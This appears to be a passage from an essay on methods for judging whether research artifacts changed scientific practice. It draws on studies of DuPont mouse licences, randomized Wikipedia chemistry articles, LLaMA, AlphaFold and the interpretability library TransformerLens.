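Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied a sharper change. DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics had to obtain costly licences and report to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. Access to mice made by other methods didn't change.

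The study covered 2,171 articles, each describing a new mouse, including 130 about Cre-lox or Onco mice. Researchers who use a mouse usually cite the article that introduced it, so citations reflect the number of users more closely here than for most machine-learning papers. After the agreements, citations of the Cre-lox and Onco articles rose by about 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a transition period and 43% later, so it did not come only from early interest.

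Murray and colleagues also found that citations from senior authors who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while those from earlier users rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The new citing articles also had more keywords that had never appeared in work on that mouse.

This is better evidence of changed practice than the 30% alone, because it suggests that people used the mice in new areas of research. But some of the newcomers may have switched from another kind of mouse. If so, total research grew by less than the measured increase.

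### A randomized experiment with Wikipedia

Thompson and Hanley (2017) ran an experiment in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*. They paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. In January 2015 they uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. Because the selection was random, later differences between the two halves are unlikely to be due to some topics already growing faster.

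Thompson and Hanley then measured how closely the wording of new papers in Elsevier's chemistry journals resembled each article. Papers drifted away from the wording of the withheld articles but moved slightly towards that of the uploaded ones. The difference was 0.033 percentage points on a similarity score that averaged about 1.48%, or roughly 2% of the average. They estimate that each uploaded article influenced about 250 papers. This figure scales up an effect equivalent to 41 Elsevier papers to the whole journal market, so it is much less certain than the change in wording.

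The effect was weakest in methods sections, where it would be the best evidence of changed practice. The estimate there was 0.012, less than half the 0.028 for introductions, and only about 1.3 times its standard error, which most researchers would not count as reliable. The paper suggests that chemists may use Wikipedia more to describe their field than to plan experiments, or that the study may have ended too soon, since it covered only papers from three to nine months after the upload.

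A randomized experiment can fail to answer the question if too few people notice the material it provides. A second set of 45 articles, on econometrics, attracted less than a thirtieth as many views as the chemistry articles. Thompson and Hanley decided that this test was too small to be informative and reported it in an appendix.

### Studies of released AI models

Recent studies have applied similar methods to AI models. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, asked whether Meta's release of LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023 stimulated new research or merely replaced older open models. Habibi compared weekly GitHub activity, such as code changes and reviews, between about 6,400 people who had contributed to the code of language-model papers and about 4,800 contributors to popular GitHub projects unrelated to AI.

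Activity among the language-model researchers rose by 40% to 140% relative to the others, depending on the method and period. Occasional users weigh heavily in these percentages because Habibi calculated each person's change relative to their own earlier average and then averaged the results. Going from one contribution in ten weeks to one a week, for example, would count as a 900% increase. In absolute terms, the increase was about 0.8 contributions per person per week.

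The comparison group is the main weakness. Language-model research was booming in early 2023, while the popular projects used for comparison had no similar boom. Activity among the language-model researchers was already rising moderately before the release. Habibi still found an increase after adjusting for earlier trends, and a smaller one when the analysis stopped just before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. But Habibi had no data on which researchers used LLaMA, and acknowledges that this makes causal claims difficult. The results are consistent with LLaMA having stimulated research, but without it the same people might have been almost as busy with other models.

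It still goes further than *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), a position paper that calls the uptake of LLaMA a "natural experiment". The paper cites about 15,800 citations, 58,000 GitHub stars, 7.7 million downloads of the most popular version, and more than 60 studies that used models derived from LLaMA. These figures show heavy use, but the paper has no comparison group to show what would have happened without LLaMA's release.

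AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, offers a better comparison. In July 2021, researchers all gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures at once. The predictions were much more useful for proteins whose structures had not already been solved by experiment. According to a study by Hill and Stein, as quoted by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, research on unsolved proteins grew by 23% to 32% relative to solved ones.

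In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein report that the rate at which scientists determined structures by experiment hardly changed. That rate alone would not reveal a large change in how scientists did the work, described in *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, NBER's August 2026 summary of the study. Many began to use AlphaFold's predictions as starting points for interpreting X-ray data. Among proteins with no solved structural neighbour, the probability of using a starting point rose by 21 percentage points, and by the end of the period more than half of such structures relied on AlphaFold's predictions.

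Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, also studied AlphaFold 2. They compared it with a baseline of structural biology and with other major advances of the time, according to *Impacts of AI in science*, a page by their organisation, the Innovation Growth Lab. Google DeepMind funded the work, but the lab kept control of the methods and report. In *AI and science are colliding*, the lab reports more exploration and a higher rate of experimental validation of protein structures, but only a moderate and mixed effect on patents and clinical work.

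The higher rate of experimental work seems to conflict with Hill and Stein's finding. Both results could be right if AlphaFold's users did more experiments while others did fewer, or if unusually productive scientists adopted it sooner. In the second case, part of the difference would be a selection effect, as it was for the cell collections.

### Artifacts released to everyone at once

Most libraries and benchmarks appear on a public site the day their makers announce them. This makes the biological studies hard to copy, because there is no period in which some people have access and others don't. Furman and Stern could observe materials for years before the materials moved, but a typical library has no such history.

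A change of licence is closer to the mouse study. Meta released LLaMA for non-commercial use only but allowed commercial use of Llama 2 in July 2023. Researchers could compare companies, which gained new rights, with universities, which mostly didn't need them. But Llama 2 was also a different model, so the comparison would mix the effect of the licence with the effect of any improvement in the model. A licence change for an otherwise identical artifact would be more informative.

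The AlphaFold approach probably transfers best, because it depends on differences in need rather than access. A library may support some kinds of model and not others, and a benchmark may cover English and Spanish but not Hindi. If papers on the supported models or languages changed more than the rest, and both groups had followed similar trends beforehand, that would be evidence of an effect. But makers often support whatever is becoming popular, so growth that was already under way could again be mistaken for an effect of the artifact.

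Makers can't easily withhold a public artifact from a random half of its users, but they can randomize help with using it. Suppose the makers of a safety benchmark offer free setup help to 100 of 200 laboratories, chosen at random. Later, 60% of the laboratories they helped use the benchmark, compared with 40% of the rest, and 35% routinely test for the risk it covers, compared with 30%. If the help works only by getting more laboratories to use the benchmark, the effect on those extra users is

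(35 − 30) / (60 − 40) = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

With only 200 laboratories, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 1,400 laboratories in each group, more than many research fields have. Researchers in small fields can run such experiments only if the effect is large or they can randomize something more numerous, such as individual students.

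Once reviewers expect every paper to report a score on a benchmark, the benchmark affects even researchers who never chose it, so no unaffected group remains for comparison. An experiment would have to take place before the benchmark became standard.

### Evidence for a single artifact

Without a comparison group, several weaker kinds of evidence can still support or undermine a claim about one artifact. The first to look for is a change in methods after its release. For example, if papers in a field tested two models on average before a library made it easier to test more, and ten soon after, the timing would be consistent with the library having an effect. The change may have started earlier, so it helps to read papers from several years before the release. It also helps to check whether cheaper computing or a new model could explain the change.

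Use by people with no connection to the authors is stronger evidence that an artifact changed research practice than use by co-authors, students and colleagues, who may use it because they know its maker. Outsiders have to find the artifact, learn it and prefer it to what they used before. Use that continues for years is also stronger evidence than a surge of interest at launch, although people may keep using an old artifact because switching is too much trouble.

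Decisions are more direct evidence that an artifact changed research practice, such as when engineers undo a change to a model because its benchmark score fell. The evidence is stronger if a dated message or code change records the reason.

What users did when the artifact broke or its makers replaced it can also show how much they depend on it now. If most switched to a rival within a week, the artifact was probably easy to replace by then. If they stopped the work, repaired the code themselves or stayed on an old version, they probably valued something that the alternatives lacked. Current dependence can differ from the effect of the original release, since good rivals may exist today only because the first tool showed that people wanted such a tool.

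### TransformerLens and its alternatives

TransformerLens, a Python library that Neel Nanda released in 2022, illustrates how much this kind of evidence can establish. Researchers use it for mechanistic interpretability, in which they try to work out what algorithms a model has learned. The library lets them save a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, and change or replace them while the model runs. For example, when a model is answering a question about the capital of France, a researcher can replace one activation with the matching activation from the same question about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation probably carries information about the country.

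In the TransformerLens documentation, Nanda describes what tools researchers had without the library. After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, he was frustrated by the lack of public tools for looking inside models. Anthropic had a tool called Garcon, which inspired the library's main features. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes Garcon as closed-source, so outsiders couldn't use it. TransformerLens therefore probably made more difference outside Anthropic than inside it. But this account comes from the library's creator, who had an obvious interest in its success.

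Outsiders had other options. Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp* that early researchers wrote their own "hooks", short pieces of code that intercept activations, in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The references in *pyvene* (2024), a paper on a rival library, also list BauKit, a public toolkit from 2022, and more alternatives followed.

| Alternative | Date | Main difference from TransformerLens |
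|---|---|---|
| Hand-written PyTorch hooks | Before 2022 | Users write and maintain the code themselves |
| Garcon | 2021 | Not public |
| BauKit | 2022 | A separate public toolkit |
| NNsight | 2024 | Works directly on Hugging Face's versions of models |
| pyvene | 2024 | Supports more complex changes to activations, and models other than transformers |
| nnterp | 2025 | Adds consistent names for a model's parts to NNsight |

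The dates for NNsight, pyvene and nnterp are those of their papers, and the code may have been public earlier. In 2022, the main alternative to TransformerLens for many outsiders was probably to write their own hooks. If so, it mostly saved them time, like the library that spared 70 groups from writing their own code. By 2024, new users could choose between several public libraries, so more of its later users may have chosen it in place of a similar library. Nobody appears to have surveyed users about what they would have done without it, so neither effect can be quantified.

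### Who used TransformerLens, and for how long

TransformerLens's documentation lists eight pieces of research that used the library. Nanda is an author of five. The other three include Conmy and colleagues' method for automatically finding circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. Six of the eight items are formal papers, all from 2023, and two are online posts. The mid-2026 version of the documentation lists the same eight items as an earlier copy, so the list can't show whether use grew or declined after 2023.

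Its section of user examples includes Connor Kissane's partial replication of a well-known study from Anthropic's interpretability team. This fits Nanda's claim that the library helped people outside large companies do such work, but it doesn't show that the replication would have been impossible with hand-written hooks.

More recent evidence comes from *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which released a library for tracing how a model arrives at an output. By default, the library builds directly on TransformerLens's code. The authors worked at the University of Amsterdam and Anthropic. Nanda wasn't among them, though he is connected to Anthropic through an earlier job there. The paper came out in November 2025, about three years after TransformerLens, so publicity at TransformerLens's launch can't explain this use.

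The same paper shows that TransformerLens had become partly replaceable. Users of circuit-tracer can choose NNsight instead, and Hanna and colleagues state that both provide the same functions, though for different models. They describe libraries that give access to a model's internals as foundational and name four of them, so the paper is clearer evidence for the importance of this kind of tool than for that of TransformerLens in particular.

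Two reviews suggest that the library remained well known, though neither measures how many researchers use it. *Interpreto* (2025) lists it among several tools for reading and changing activations, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026) calls it a key practical tool for experiments on circuits.

TransformerLens may also have influenced how people enter the field. ARENA, a set of tutorials on mechanistic interpretability, teaches the subject with TransformerLens. Students may go on to use the same methods in their own research, but they may also use the library only because the course taught them with it. Following students from before and after the course adopted TransformerLens would help to distinguish these possibilities, but no such study seems to exist.

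None of these sources gives dated figures for downloads, stars or dependents. The documentation has a live download counter, but it shows only the current total, not how it grew. Monthly downloads could be reconstructed from PyPI's public log, though automated builds would make the counts uncertain. A search of papers from 2020 to 2026 would be more useful, because it could show whether experiments that change activations became more common after 2022, and whether researchers used TransformerLens, a rival or their own code.

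### What happened when the tools broke or changed

TransformerLens originally had its own version of each type of model. This gave every model the same layout, but the maintainers had to adapt each new type by hand, and Dumas notes that the results could differ slightly from the original model's. NNsight avoids these problems by using Hugging Face's code directly, but then the same parts have different names in different types of model.

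Relying on Hugging Face's code has risks too. A 2025 update changed how some Qwen and Llama models returned their activations, and Dumas says this caused unnoticed errors in many interpretability experiments. His library, nnterp, runs automatic checks whenever it loads a model, and he reports that they caught the problem on the first day. He built nnterp on NNsight to offer a uniform layout, as TransformerLens does, but without separate versions of models. This suggests that TransformerLens's uniform layout was valuable even to someone who built on a rival library, though Dumas might have thought of consistent names without it.

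TransformerLens later moved in the same direction. In version 3, its maintainers recommend a new interface that keeps Hugging Face's original calculations by default and supports more than 9,000 models, compared with "50+" in the earlier documentation. The old interface still works, but they advise against using it and provide a guide to switching. They also offer a compatibility mode that reproduces the old numerical results, presumably because some users need them.

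This change gives researchers a good opportunity to study dependence. They could take public projects that used the old interface and count how many moved to version 3, stayed on version 2, switched to NNsight or stopped work. Projects that had already finished would need to be counted separately, because their authors have no reason to update them. No such count seems to have been published yet.

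TransformerLens's maintainers had to add each type of model by hand, so support arrived at different times, which offers a way to estimate the library's effect on research. Researchers could measure how often papers reported changing a model's activations before and after TransformerLens supported it, then compare the difference with the trend for models not yet supported. They would need to check that interest in the supported models wasn't already rising faster, since the maintainers had good reason to add popular models first.

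On the existing evidence, people beyond Nanda's immediate collaborators used TransformerLens and built on it for at least three years, and it probably saved many of them from writing their own code. It may also have brought new people into the field, but the evidence for that comes mostly from its creator and from the existence of tutorials. There is no basis for estimating how many papers exist only because of it.
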